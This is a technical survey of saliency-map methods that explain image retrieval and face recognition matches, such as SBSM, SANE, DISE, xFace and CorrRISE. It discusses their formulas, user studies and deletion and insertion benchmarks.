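*Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Dong, Collins and Hoogs, 2019) sets out to explain the results of search engines that take an image as the query. Such an engine ranks the images in an archive by how far their embeddings are from the query's embedding. In one of the paper's examples, the query and two of the results each show a dog and a car mirror. The user can't tell whether the engine matched the dog, the mirror or something else.

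Their similarity-based saliency maps (SBSM) leave the query Q whole and slide a square block over a retrieved image A. Each position of the block has a mask m_i that is 0 inside the block and 1 elsewhere. With f for the network that computes the embeddings, SBSM needs the distance between the two images before and after masking:

$$D=\text{dist}\bigl(f(Q),f(A)\bigr),\qquad D'_i=\text{dist}\bigl(f(Q),f(A\odot m_i)\bigr)$$

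It assigns any increase in distance to the pixels under the block, and then averages over the blocks:

$$K_i=\max(D'_i-D,\,0)\,(1-m_i),\qquad \text{SBSM}=\frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i(1-m_i)}$$

SBSM gives each pixel the average increase in distance over the blocks that covered it, whereas RISE averages the score over the masks that left the pixel visible. Because SBSM subtracts the original distance D, a region with no effect gets a value of zero instead of the mean score that RISE would give it.

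SBSM has no sampling noise because nothing in it is random. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues used a 20×20-pixel block that moved four pixels at a time, which gives 2,704 positions on a 224×224 image. But SBSM, like Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, can miss evidence that appears twice in an image. The block also covers less than 1% of the image, so it can't hide a whole object unless the object is very small.

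In *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021) compared SBSM with versions of LIME and SHAP adapted to image pairs. They blurred the 30% of pixels ranked highest in each map and measured the effect on the similarity function, with a larger effect indicating a better map. On photographs from VOC, SBSM scored between 0.11 and 0.22 across four networks, LIME between 0.14 and 0.28, and Partition SHAP, which hides squares of several sizes, between 0.16 and 0.30. SBSM scored lowest of the four black-box methods on every network, but always higher than Grad-CAM. The comparison did not include RISE.

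The maximum in the formula discards every decrease in distance. In the dog and car example, the cosine distance to the dog photograph is 0.4. Hiding the dog raises it to 1, so the dog gets a value of 0.6. Hiding the car lowers it to 0, and SBSM replaces the change of −0.4 with zero. The car therefore gets the same value as an empty patch of lawn, even though its presence increases the distance. According to *Similarity-based Saliency Map (SBSM) Generation*, in the documentation of the xaitk-saliency software library, this is intentional, because the original method was meant to explain only regions of positive influence. Later methods, such as CorrRISE for faces and Distance Explainer for embeddings in general, keep both increases and decreases.

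Because SBSM discards decreases in distance before averaging, small changes caused by the edges of the block can also produce positive saliency in a region that has no effect overall. For example, if half of the blocks over a pixel raise the distance by 0.1 and the other half lower it by 0.1, the average change is zero, but SBSM's average is 0.05.

The same library also compares an image with itself. The original distance is then zero, so hiding a region can only increase it, and the map shows which regions affect the embedding at all. The library's example uses one photograph of a cat with a dog and another of a dog. The lowest values in their self-comparison maps are 0.06 and 0.08, so hiding any part of either photograph changed its embedding. All the maps in the example peak at 1, which suggests that the program scales each map to its own maximum. If so, their values can't show whether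 one pair depends on a region more strongly than another.

When a model compares two inputs, hidden parts of one can also be filled with content from a weaker match, an option that a single image doesn't offer. Hamilton and colleagues describe a search in which the best match for a guitar player was another guitar player and the second-best match was a guitar. When they explained the best match on its own, the map highlighted the guitar. When they filled the hidden parts with content from the second-best match, the map highlighted the player, which made the first result better than the second. They used a white-box method, but a black-box method could use the same fill.

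### Do the maps help people search?

Dong and colleagues tested SBSM with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They picked 12 query photographs that each contained objects of two classes, and chose one class as the target. The workers marked each of the top 20 results as relevant or not relevant. The search engine then trained a small classifier on these answers and ranked the results again. After two rounds, the researchers counted how many of the top 50 results contained the target. Three workers did each task with the maps and three without.

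Retrieval was better with the maps on six of the 12 tasks and worse on the other six. For a broccoli query, the share of correct results rose from 36% to 52% with the maps and to 44% without them. But we would expect an even split across tasks if the maps made no difference, so the study doesn't support the paper's conclusion that they raise retrieval scores.

Dong and colleagues put more weight on the finding that the maps improved retrieval in roughly the same tasks where workers with the maps were more confident that the engine had matched the right object. They suggest that when a map highlighted something other than the target, workers marked the image as not relevant even though it contained the target, which misled the classifier. If so, the maps may have accurately shown what the engine matched and still made the search worse.

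*Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger follow-up with 476 workers, 160 query photographs from 24 classes and an archive of about 123,000 photographs. Each worker searched for objects of one class with SBSM maps and for objects of another class without them. The main measure was the number of photographs of the target class found by the end.

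| Target class | Found with maps | Found without | Gain | p-value | Seconds with maps | Seconds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually in cluttered scenes | 18.9 | 17.7 | 6.5% | 0.09 | 589 | 441 |
| Usually small | 18.6 | 17.9 | 3.9% | 0.18 | 626 | 491 |

The p-value is the probability of a gain at least this large if the maps had no effect. Vasu and colleagues set their limit at 0.1, so they count the gain for cluttered scenes as significant. It would not be significant under the more common limit of 0.05. They found no gain for uncluttered scenes. They had also picked the 24 classes after a pilot study suggested that the maps help most in varied scenes.

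The extra time is a more serious concern. In cluttered scenes, workers with the maps took a third longer, so they found about 1.9 photographs a minute, compared with 2.4 without the maps. Workers without maps might have found more if they had spent the same extra time searching. Opinions were mixed. 83% of workers agreed that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks", but 58% said they would prefer to do the task with maps and 60% said they would prefer to do it without.

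### Medical images

Doctors can use image search to find earlier cases that resemble a new one. In *X-MIR*, Hu, Vasu and Hoogs (2022) applied saliency maps to this kind of search on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They compared SBSM with two white-box methods, one based on attention and one based on activations inside the network. According to the supplement, *X-MIRAD* (2022), the two white-box methods gave nearly identical maps. The test sets contained 100 X-rays each of normal lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19, and 90 skin images each of moles, keratosis and melanoma. Each image served once as the query, and a result was correct if it had the same diagnosis as the query.

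Hu and colleagues also adapted deletion and insertion to pairs by altering the retrieved image and tracking its cosine similarity to the query. The survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that the maps focused on medically relevant regions when the search returned an image with the right diagnosis, and on other regions when it did not. A doctor might use that difference to spot bad results, but Hu and colleagues did not test this with doctors and call for studies that do.

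Another survey, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), mentions two more kinds of map. One comes from comparing an image with itself, and the other, which the survey calls differential saliency, highlights the regions responsible for different diseases.

### Masking one image or both

So far, only one image of each pair has been masked. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, tested whether masking both gives better maps. They adapted four methods to image pairs: RISE, LIME, the sliding window and Mask, a white-box method that learns a mask by gradient descent. One of their models rates how well two items of clothing go together, using product photographs from the Polyvore Outfits collection. The other places photographs of the same kind of animal close together.

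Masking both images takes a lot of computation. With N masks for the explained image and M for the reference, there are N × M masked pairs, and Plummer and colleagues count one run of the model for each. They used 2,000 masks for the explained image and, to limit computation, only 30 for the reference, which makes 60,000 pairs. They report in their supplement that RISE took 0.3 seconds per map when they masked one image and 5.8 seconds when they masked both.

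Embedding models can avoid much of this computation. The network processes each image separately, so it can compute 2,000 embeddings for one image and 30 for the other in N + M = 2,030 runs. The 60,000 comparisons between the embeddings are simple arithmetic. The full N × M runs are necessary only if the model processes the two images together, or if a service returns only a similarity.

The more serious problem is one of meaning. Plummer and colleagues imagine two garments that count as similar if both have a special button or if both lack it. Hiding the button in one photograph lowers the similarity, but hiding it in both does not. With invented numbers:

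| Button in the explained image | Button in the reference | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 0.9 |
| hidden | visible | 0.4 |
| visible | hidden | 0.4 |
| hidden | hidden | 0.9 |

If the reference image is left unmasked, showing the button in the explained image raises the similarity from 0.4 to 0.9, and the map marks the button. If the reference's button is also hidden at random half the time, the average similarity is 0.65 whether the explained image's button is visible or hidden. The map then no longer marks the button, although the button still determines the similarity completely. Its effect is entirely an interaction between the two images, so recovering it requires analysing both sets of masks jointly.

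To compare the methods, Plummer and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on 20,000 pairs from each collection, half of them labelled as similar. They changed only the explained image and rescaled the similarities of each pair to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the areas under the curves in percent:

| Method | Images masked | Clothing, insertion | Clothing, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
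|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | one | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| LIME | one | 55.6 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Sliding window | one | 57.1 | 50.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| RISE | both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |
| Sliding window | both | 56.6 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |

RISE with a whole reference did best on clothing in both the insertion and deletion tests. On animals, it did best in insertion, while LIME did best in deletion. Plummer and colleagues attribute this to LIME's superpixels, which can remove an animal's body parts in one piece. With clothing, the important feature may be an item's outline, such as the cut of a dress, which superpixels represent badly.

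The paper concludes that masking one image generally works better than masking both. Masking one image did better in every comparison on clothing, but on animals, masking both gave RISE a better deletion score and improved both scores of the sliding window. The evidence for masking one image is therefore mixed, though it is also simpler and takes less computation. To explain the second image as well, one can swap the images' roles and run the method again. The first map shows which parts of image A matter when image B is unmasked, and the second shows which parts of B matter when A is unmasked.

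### Naming what two images share

Even a correct map may explain little about why the model rates two inputs as similar. If the model matches a ring and a necklace because both are golden, the user learns nothing from a map that highlights the necklace, since the photograph contains nothing else. Plummer and colleagues therefore built SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation), which adds a word such as "golden" or "striped" to the RISE map.

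SANE trains a separate network to recognise attributes in an image and to locate each one. It then ranks the attributes by

$$e=\phi_1\,\hat a+\phi_2\cos(m,n)+\phi_3\,\text{TCAV}$$

where â is the network's confidence that the attribute is present, m the RISE map for the pair, n the map of where the attribute appears, and TCAV a measure of how much the attribute matters to the similarity model in general. The three factors φ come from a search on separate data. An attribute ranks high if it is clearly present, lies where the RISE map is hot and tends to affect the model's similarities.

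To test the chosen attribute, Plummer and colleagues replaced the explained image with similar images that lacked it. On the animal images, similarity fell by 24.1%, compared with 8.5% for a random attribute. But it still fell by 22.0% when they chose the attribute by TCAV alone. TCAV ranks the attributes in the same order for every pair, so the RISE map of the particular pair contributed little to this result. The full method's advantage was clearer on clothing, where similarity fell by 11.8%, compared with 8.5% for TCAV alone.

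They also asked 59 people to guess which of two images the model had rated as more similar to a third. Different groups saw different explanations:

| Explanation shown | Clothing, correct guesses | Animals, correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| random maps | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| RISE maps | 56.7% | 53.8% |
| SANE attributes | 68.9% | 61.3% |
| RISE maps and SANE attributes | 70.0% | 52.5% |

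On clothing, people who saw RISE maps guessed less accurately than people who saw no explanation, yet all of them said the maps had helped. On animals, RISE maps seem to have raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points, but random maps raised it by eight. The groups were small, with between one and four answers per question, so differences of a few points may be chance. The clothing result still shows that users' opinions are poor evidence that a map works, because people can find a map helpful even when it leads them to the wrong answer.

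## How do random masks explain a face recognition match?

A face recognition system matches two photographs by comparing their embeddings, so the methods for image pairs apply to it directly. But a user may want the map to explain why two photographs match, why two others don't, or why the system ranked one person above another, and these explanations can highlight different parts of the same face.

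### What counts as an explanation

In *Explainable Face Recognition* (2020), Williford, May and Byrne asked why a system matches a face with one person rather than another. Their method uses three photographs: a probe (the face to recognise), a mate (another photograph of the same person) and a non-mate (a photograph of somebody else). It maps the regions of the probe that make it more similar to the mate and less similar to the non-mate. They used three photographs instead of two because the eyes and nose dominate almost any comparison of two faces, so a map of a single pair shows little about what distinguishes a person from a lookalike.

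With invented numbers:

| Hidden in the probe | Similarity to the mate | Similarity to the non-mate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| eyes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| mouth | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The eyes contribute most to the similarity with the mate, but they contribute just as much to the similarity with the non-mate. Only hiding the mouth narrows the gap between the two similarities, so a triplet map marks the mouth, whereas a map of the matching pair marks the eyes most strongly.

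Williford and colleagues built a version of RISE for triplets, called DISE (Density-based Input Sampling for Explanation). Leaving aside a margin term, the weight of a mask is

$$w=\max\bigl(0,\ G(p)-G(\hat p)\bigr),\qquad G(p)=\lVert p-n\rVert^2-\lVert p-m\rVert^2$$

where p, m and n are the embeddings of the probe, mate and non-mate, and p̂ is the embedding of the masked probe. For embeddings of length one, G is twice the gap in the table, so hiding the mouth gets a weight of 0.2 and hiding the eyes a weight of zero. Each mask hides only two small patches, and DISE adds its weight to the regions it hides. To save runs, DISE places the patches mainly where a white-box method has already found important pixels, and never in the half of the image that this method ranks lowest. The map therefore can't reveal that the network uses the background if the white-box method missed it.

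Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, object that a verification system judges each pair separately, without a third photograph. Mery and Morris (2022) had already dropped the non-mate and explained a match by the relevant parts of the two photographs. Lu and colleagues extended this to non-matches. They define an explanation as the similar regions if the system declares a match and the dissimilar regions if it declares a non-match.

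Both definitions are valid because they suit different users. Someone rejected at a border gate needs an explanation of one pair. A police examiner with a list of candidates may need to know why the first ranks above the second, which the triplet addresses. The dissimilar regions are more contentious. In *FAME*, a paper on a gradient-based alternative, Zhang and Günther (2026) doubt that these regions always make sense, since a person can't easily judge which parts of two different faces should count as most dissimilar.

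### Hiding one part of the face at a time

Mery and Morris published six kinds of saliency map for face verification, all based on changing one photograph and observing the similarity. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) adapted two of them. Single removal hides one patch at a time, like the sliding square. Greedy removal hides the patch whose removal affects the similarity most, leaves it hidden and searches for the next, so it can find a region that matters only after another is hidden.

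In a follow-up, Mery added parts of the face as well as removing them, both individually and in combination. The two operations can give different results. For example, if either eye is enough for a match, removing one eye has no effect, but adding one to a face without eyes does.

*xFace* is a more systematic method, which Knoche and Rigoll (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, designed for photographs of 112 by 112 pixels. It slides squares of 7, 14 and 28 pixels over each photograph in steps of five pixels, which makes 1,058 masked versions per photograph. With d for the cosine distance of the whole pair, d_i for the distance with square i in place, and M_i for an array that is 1 under the square and 0 elsewhere, the map for one size of square is

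$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-d)\,M_i$$

xFace colours a region green, for similar, if hiding it moved the faces apart (a positive value), and red if hiding it moved them closer together (a negative value). It then divides the map for each of the three square sizes by the area of the square, because larger squares cover each pixel more often, and averages the results.

Knoche and Rigoll tried three ways of pairing the masked photographs. The first compares a masked version of one photograph with the unmasked version of the other. The second compares it with every masked version of the other and averages the distances. The third masks the same area in both photographs, which produces a single map for the pair and works best for frontal faces that are aligned with each other.

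Their examples include a matching pair in which hiding the eyes and mouth increased the measured similarity, and a non-matching pair with very similar noses. They also pasted part of one face onto the other, so they knew which region was identical. When they copied both eyes or half of the face, the maps marked the copied region as similar and the rest as dissimilar. The effect was weaker when they copied one eye and the mouth. These three pasted examples were selected, but they test the maps against a known answer, which is not possible with ordinary photographs.

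Changing the size of the square affected the maps strongly, but changing its shape had almost no effect. Black squares gave the weakest maps, and there was little difference between grey, white and noisy ones. Knoche and Rigoll also warn that their method can't reveal global similarities such as skin colour or the shape of the face. A small square leaves most of the skin visible wherever it is placed. Random masks have the same limitation unless they hide nearly all of the face.

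### Hiding the same feature in both faces

Square masks don't follow the boundaries between facial features, such as an eye and a cheek. Doh and colleagues used MediaPipe, Google's software for locating points on a face, to divide each photograph into 13 parts, including the background. They hid the same part in both photographs, even if its position differed, and measured how much the similarity fell. This produced a map and a chart with one value per part.

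They limited the maps to the eight parts with the greatest effect on the network's embeddings over 200 photographs. To offset the advantage of large parts, they multiply the fall in similarity by a weight proportional to

$$\frac{\text{area of image }A}{\text{area of the part in }A}\times\frac{\text{area of image }B}{\text{area of the part in }B}$$

This probably overcorrects. If an eye has a fifth of the area of a cheek in both photographs, its weight is 25 times the cheek's, so the eye gets the higher value even if hiding the cheek lowers the similarity 20 times as much as hiding the eye does.

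Doh and colleagues repeated the pasting test. The similarity score rose, and most of the pasted regions that had looked dissimilar now looked similar, but some unaltered parts, such as an eye or a cheek, also changed colour. They suggest that the network processes the face as a whole, so a new mouth can change the contribution of an eye. Some of the pasted rectangles also overlapped neighbouring parts. The method works poorly when one face is in profile and the other is frontal, because hiding the corresponding features then removes very different areas from the two images.

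A more basic problem is that hiding a region in both photographs gives the faces the same black patch, which makes them identical there. Lu and colleagues report that a recognition system can match two unrelated faces when both are masked. A rise in similarity may therefore come from the patches rather than from removing a dissimilar feature.

### S-RISE and FV-RISE

S-RISE, introduced in *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps*, stays closest to the original RISE. It splits a triplet into a pair with the mate and a pair with the non-mate, and explains each separately. A mask consists of several blurred spots at random places, each with the bell-shaped profile of a Gaussian curve. As in the basic pairwise version of RISE, the weight s_i is the cosine similarity of the masked photograph and the whole one:

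$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,M_i$$

It then swaps the photographs to map the other face. The default is 1,000 masks.

Unlike RISE, this formula doesn't divide by the average mask. If the spots are centred at random points inside the picture, pixels near the border are visible less often than those in the middle, and the map will favour the middle of the face.

S-RISE finally rescales the maps according to the difference in similarity between the two pairs, which makes the maps for the non-mates much paler in the published examples. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* presents this paleness as the reason the network classifies them as different people, but the paleness only reflects the similarity score and adds no evidence from the masks.

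*XAIface* (Mirabet-Herranz, Winter and colleagues, 2024) presents a demonstration program for face recognition that includes FV-RISE, which takes another approach to dissimilarity. FV-RISE applies 10,000 masks with a grid of 5 by 5 cells to the probe and compares each resulting similarity score with that of the unmasked pair. It sorts the masks into two groups by this comparison and computes a weighted sum for each group, which gives one map of similar regions and one of dissimilar regions. Users see the similarity map if the system accepts the pair and the dissimilarity map if it rejects the pair. For a very similar pair, almost every mask is likely to lower the score, which would leave few masks for the dissimilarity map.

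### CorrRISE

CorrRISE (Correlation-based RISE) gets both maps from all the masks together. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, use 1,000 masks, each with ten black patches of 30 by 30 pixels, on photographs of 112 by 112 pixels. The patches can overlap. In pseudocode:

```
inputs: face images A and B, network f, number of masks N

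a = f(A)                        # embeddings of the whole faces
b = f(B)
for k = 1 to N:
    M[k] = 112 x 112 array of ones
    repeat 10 times:
        set a randomly placed 30 x 30 patch of M[k] to 0
    score_A[k] = cosine(f(A * M[k]), b)
    score_B[k] = cosine(f(B * M[k]), a)

for each pixel x:
    S_A[x] = correlation between M[1..N][x] and score_A[1..N]
    S_B[x] = correlation between M[1..N][x] and score_B[1..N]

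similarity maps    = positive values of S_A and S_B
dissimilarity maps = negative values of S_A and S_B
```

The program uses the same masks for both photographs but masks only one photograph at a time, because two masked faces can falsely match. Explaining a pair takes 2,002 runs of the network. The earlier version, from 2023, used 500 masks and filled their patches with random values between 0 and 1 instead of zeros, so the patches dimmed the face without always hiding it.

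The correlation is Pearson's, the usual measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. For pixel λ it is

$$r(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)\,\bigl(M_i(\lambda)-\bar M(\lambda)\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\ \sum_i \bigl(M_i(\lambda)-\bar M(\lambda)\bigr)^2}}$$

and lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the similarity tends to be higher when the pixel is visible, and negative if it tends to be higher when the pixel is hidden.

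### Why correlation ranks pixels as RISE does

Lu and colleagues call the correlation the key innovation of CorrRISE. The correlation ranks pixels exactly as RISE does if the masks keep every pixel equally often and there are enough masks for sampling noise not to matter. This follows from a short derivation that their papers do not contain.

Let S(λ) be the RISE value of a pixel, m the mean score, σ the standard deviation of the scores and p the keep probability. The earlier formula for the RISE value gives the covariance of score and visibility:

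$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(s,M(\lambda)\bigr)=p\,\bigl(S(\lambda)-m\bigr)$$

A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A mask value that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

$$r(\lambda)=\frac{p\,\bigl(S(\lambda)-m\bigr)}{\sigma\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{S(\lambda)-m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If p is the same for every pixel, only S(λ) varies over the map. The correlation is then the RISE value minus one constant, with the result multiplied by another, so both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

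For the three-region classifier from earlier, the RISE values are 0.65 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.375 for C, and the scores have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.295. At p = 0.5 the square root equals 1, so the correlations are 0.93 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C. The regions keep the same order, and centring alone would also have given C a value of zero.

So if CorrRISE produces better maps than RISE, there must be another reason. Possible reasons are centring, which is part of the correlation and reduces sampling noise, the separation of positive from negative values, unequal coverage of the photograph, and different masks. We can't separate these using the published comparison, because Lu and colleagues took their RISE baseline from Mery's adaptation, which uses Gaussian masks. A direct test would apply both formulas to the same masks and scores, with no further runs of the network.

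### Where the patches fall

Lu and colleagues say only that CorrRISE places its patches at "random locations", which doesn't establish whether it keeps every pixel equally often. If patches can extend beyond the image border, so that every pixel is equally likely to be covered, each pixel is visible in 63% of the masks and the derivation applies.

Each patch has 83 possible positions in each direction if it must lie wholly inside the photograph. In each direction, 30 of these positions cover a pixel in the middle, so one patch covers that pixel with a probability of (30/83)² = 0.13, and all ten patches miss it in 25% of masks. A corner pixel lies under only one of the 6,889 possible patches and is visible in 99.9% of masks. In about a quarter of runs with 1,000 masks, no mask hides a given corner pixel, so its correlation is undefined.

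The ranking of pixels changes when masks cover some pixels more often than others. If a pixel's visibility changes the average score by Δ, the correlation between its visibility and the score is Δ√(p(1 − p))/σ, where p is the probability that the pixel is visible and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. When patches must lie wholly inside the photograph, a pixel halfway along an edge is covered less often and gets only about half the correlation of a central pixel with the same Δ. This favours the middle of the picture, where the face is.

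Using a fixed number of patches per mask can also make CorrRISE mark the background as dissimilar when it has no effect on the score. A mask with a patch on the background has one fewer patch to put on the face. Suppose each patch on the face lowers the similarity by 0.05 and patches on the background have no effect. Ten patches on the face lower the similarity by 0.50, but nine on the face and one on the background lower it by only 0.45. The similarity is therefore higher when a patch hides part of the background.

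More generally, if the effects of the patches add up, a pixel gets a positive value only if patches over it lower the similarity more than patches elsewhere do. A value of zero therefore means that patches over the pixel have an average effect, not that they have no effect. RISE's original masks largely avoid this problem because the cells of their grid are independent. CorrRISE could avoid it by drawing the number of patches from a Poisson distribution, which would make patches in separate places independent too.

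### Finding one person among many

Identification compares a probe with a collection of photographs, called the gallery, and ranks the gallery by similarity. Lu and colleagues define an explanation of identification as a set of maps showing which parts of the highest-ranked gallery photographs resemble the probe. They use the top five, and CorrRISE can explain these five pairs one at a time without modification. With 1,000 masks for each gallery photograph, this takes 5,000 masked runs.

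In one example, the map for the first-ranked photograph shows high similarity to the probe. The maps highlight the central face in the second photograph, the nose in the third, and the glasses in the fourth and fifth. In another example, CorrRISE highlights the nose and beard of the first-ranked photograph, whereas one gradient method highlights the eyebrows. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell which map is more accurate by looking at them.

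They interpret weaker colours in the lower-ranked photographs as lower similarity, but a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. If showing the nose raises the similarity by 0.20 in one pair and by 0.05 in another, and the scores of the first pair vary four times as much, the nose gets the same correlation in both. Colours can therefore be compared within a map, but not between gallery photographs.

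Separate maps also don't directly explain why one person ranks above another. To explain the ranking, an experimenter could mask the probe, record its similarity to both gallery photographs, and correlate the masks with the difference between the two similarities. This would be a black-box counterpart of Williford and colleagues' triplet. 1,000 masked runs would be enough to compare the probe with any number of gallery photographs.

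### Occluded faces, profile views and false matches

For four pairs that the network correctly matched, the CorrRISE maps mostly highlight the eyes, nose and mouth, though one match depends more on a cheek and another on an open mouth. Lu and colleagues conclude from such examples that CorrRISE has no significant bias across demographic groups, but a few selected photographs can't establish that.

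Partly covered faces allow a partial check of the saliency maps, because a covered feature can't contribute to a match. S-RISE highlighted the eyes when the person wore a face mask, and the mouth and nose when the person wore sunglasses. CorrRISE also highlighted the uncovered parts. It marked face masks as dissimilar, and in one case did the same for another person's face.

The similarity maps look as expected, but the dissimilarity maps are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues note that the dissimilarity maps often highlight backgrounds and hats as well. A patch over a hat or a face mask probably lowers the score less than a patch over the eyes, so the fixed number of patches could produce the same pattern even if the hat or face mask itself had no effect on the score. Hiding only the face mask and measuring the similarity again would show whether the face mask lowers the score.

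With profile views, the network matched two pairs correctly and wrongly rejected two others. In the correct matches, the maps highlight cheeks and noses that are visible in both photographs. In one of the rejected pairs, the dissimilarity map highlights the left eye of the frontal face, which is out of view in the profile. This suggests that the eye lowered the similarity because it had no counterpart in the profile, not because the two photographs showed different eyes. The map alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because hiding the eye can raise the similarity in either case.

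An explanation would be most useful for false matches. In one example, a probe closely resembled both a photograph of the same person and one of somebody else, and the network accepted both. For the wrong person, CorrRISE highlighted the nose and mouth and found no strongly dissimilar region. Lu and colleagues think this explains the error. But the nose and mouth also dominate the maps for many correct matches, so a user who saw only this map couldn't tell that the match was false. The map also doesn't show whether the pair would fall below the threshold if the nose and mouth were hidden, which one more run of the network would show.

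Comparing two networks on the same photographs is more informative. ArcFace, the network in most of these examples, wrongly matched photographs of two different people, while another network, AdaFace, correctly rejected the match. The ArcFace map has strong similar regions and almost no dissimilar ones, whereas the AdaFace map has strong dissimilar regions. Because both networks received the same pair of photographs, the difference between the maps must come from the networks or from the random masks. Repeating the run with new masks would separate these two causes.

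## How accurate are the face maps, and why are non-matches harder to explain?

Looking at face maps doesn't show which is more accurate, so Lu and colleagues adapted the deletion and insertion tests to face recognition. For a classifier, these tests track the probability of one class in one photograph. Lu and colleagues instead blur every map slightly, mask the same percentage of top-ranked pixels in every photograph of a collection, and measure how many pairs the system still judges correctly. The deletion score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the percentage of pixels masked.

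Insertion instead adds the top pixels to plain images. Similarity maps are scored on pairs that show the same person, and dissimilarity maps on pairs that show different people. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) say in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* that they added the blur because gradient methods mark scattered single pixels, which often led to unbalanced deletion and insertion scores.

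Accuracy changes only when a pair's similarity crosses the threshold, so a smaller fall doesn't change the curve. A collection would have a deletion score of 23% if the system accepted every same-person pair until 23% of the pixels were removed and rejected them all from then on. The score is an average for a method, so it doesn't show whether any single map is right.

### The hiding game and the inpainting game

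In 2018, Castañón and Byrne introduced a related test, the hiding game, in *Visualizing and Quantifying Discriminative Features for Face Recognition*. It first hides the pixels a map ranks least important, so the better the map, the longer the network should keep recognising the face. Using maps from excitation backpropagation, a white-box method, they hid 70% of the pixels and the network still classified over 80% of 1,000 photographs correctly.

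Hiding the least important 70% of pixels leaves the same pixels in view as inserting the most important 30%, so with the same fill, the hiding game is the insertion test run backwards. Even so, Lu and colleagues consider the game too imprecise to separate good methods. They base this on *Discriminative Deep Feature Visualization for Explainable Face Recognition*, in which Xu, Lu and Ebrahimi (2023) blurred pixels instead of masking them. On LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), a standard set of face photographs, the five methods they compared scored between 88.05% and 90.39%. Their own method came first and xFace second, with 90.14%.

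The narrow range may come more from the set-up than from the game. The blur may have hidden too little, and the test seems to have included pairs of different people, which a system gets right by rejecting every pair. With plain images and only same-person pairs, Lu and colleagues' insertion scores on LFW range from 68.90% for an adapted Grad-CAM to 87.15% for CorrRISE.

The inpainting game of Williford and colleagues tests explanation methods on faces where the correct answer is known. They took 561 photographs of 95 people and used a generative network to repaint one part of each face, such as the nose or the eyebrows, so that it looked like a slightly different person. An explanation method then gets a triplet of a probe, a mate and a non-mate, in which the non-mate is a repainted photograph of the same person. Only the repainted part distinguishes the mate from the non-mate, so the map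 should mark that part of the probe.

Williford and colleagues score a map by replacing the pixels it marks in the probe with pixels from a repainted version that the explanation method never receives. They then check whether the network identifies the altered probe as the non-mate. A map that marks the whole face could pass this test, so they compare methods at a fixed false alarm rate, the share of pixels outside the repainted part that the maps mark.

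A triplet is useful only if the network can tell the original from the repainted face. The ResNet-101 network could do this for only 543 of the 3,648 triplets. On these, DISE, Williford and colleagues' version of RISE for triplets, changed the identity in 44% of cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. Subtree EBP, their new white-box method, did so in 27%, and the best older method in 17%. The difference was largest for eyebrows, at 72% for DISE and 7% for subtree EBP. Williford and colleagues suggest that a white-box method can't separate the eyebrows from the eyes if the network doesn't represent them separately, whereas a mask can cover the eyebrows alone. On LightCNN, a shallower network, subtree EBP did better than DISE overall.

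The game suits methods that explain triplets, so it can't directly score a CorrRISE map of a single pair. Lu and colleagues also object to the effort of repainting thousands of images.

### Two gradient methods

The main white-box competitors of CorrRISE are xSSAB and FGGB. Both use the fact that, for embeddings a and b of length one, cosine similarity is a sum with one product for each dimension:

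$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{N}a_k b_k$$

Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) introduced xSSAB in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*. The method divides the decision threshold equally among the dimensions. With a threshold of 0.28 and 512 dimensions, each share is 0.00055. A dimension's product counts as an argument for a match if it reaches this share, and as an argument against if it doesn't. xSSAB uses gradients to calculate how strongly each pixel affects each group of arguments, then subtracts the map of arguments against from the map of arguments for.

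FGGB (Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation) comes from the same three researchers as CorrRISE. It computes a separate gradient map G_k for every dimension of the embedding, because raw gradients fluctuate and an important dimension can have a very small one. It scales these maps to the same overall size and adds them up:

$$S=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|G_k|}{\lVert G_k\rVert}\left(a_k b_k-\frac{t}{N}\right)$$

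where t is the decision threshold. Positive values of S form the similarity map and negative values the dissimilarity map.

### Results on LFW

Lu and colleagues ran all the methods in this table themselves, on ArcFace. The scores are percentages:

| Method | Type | Same person, deletion | Same person, insertion | Different people, deletion | Different people, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
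| CorrRISE | black-box | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| xFace | black-box | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| FGGB | white-box | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |
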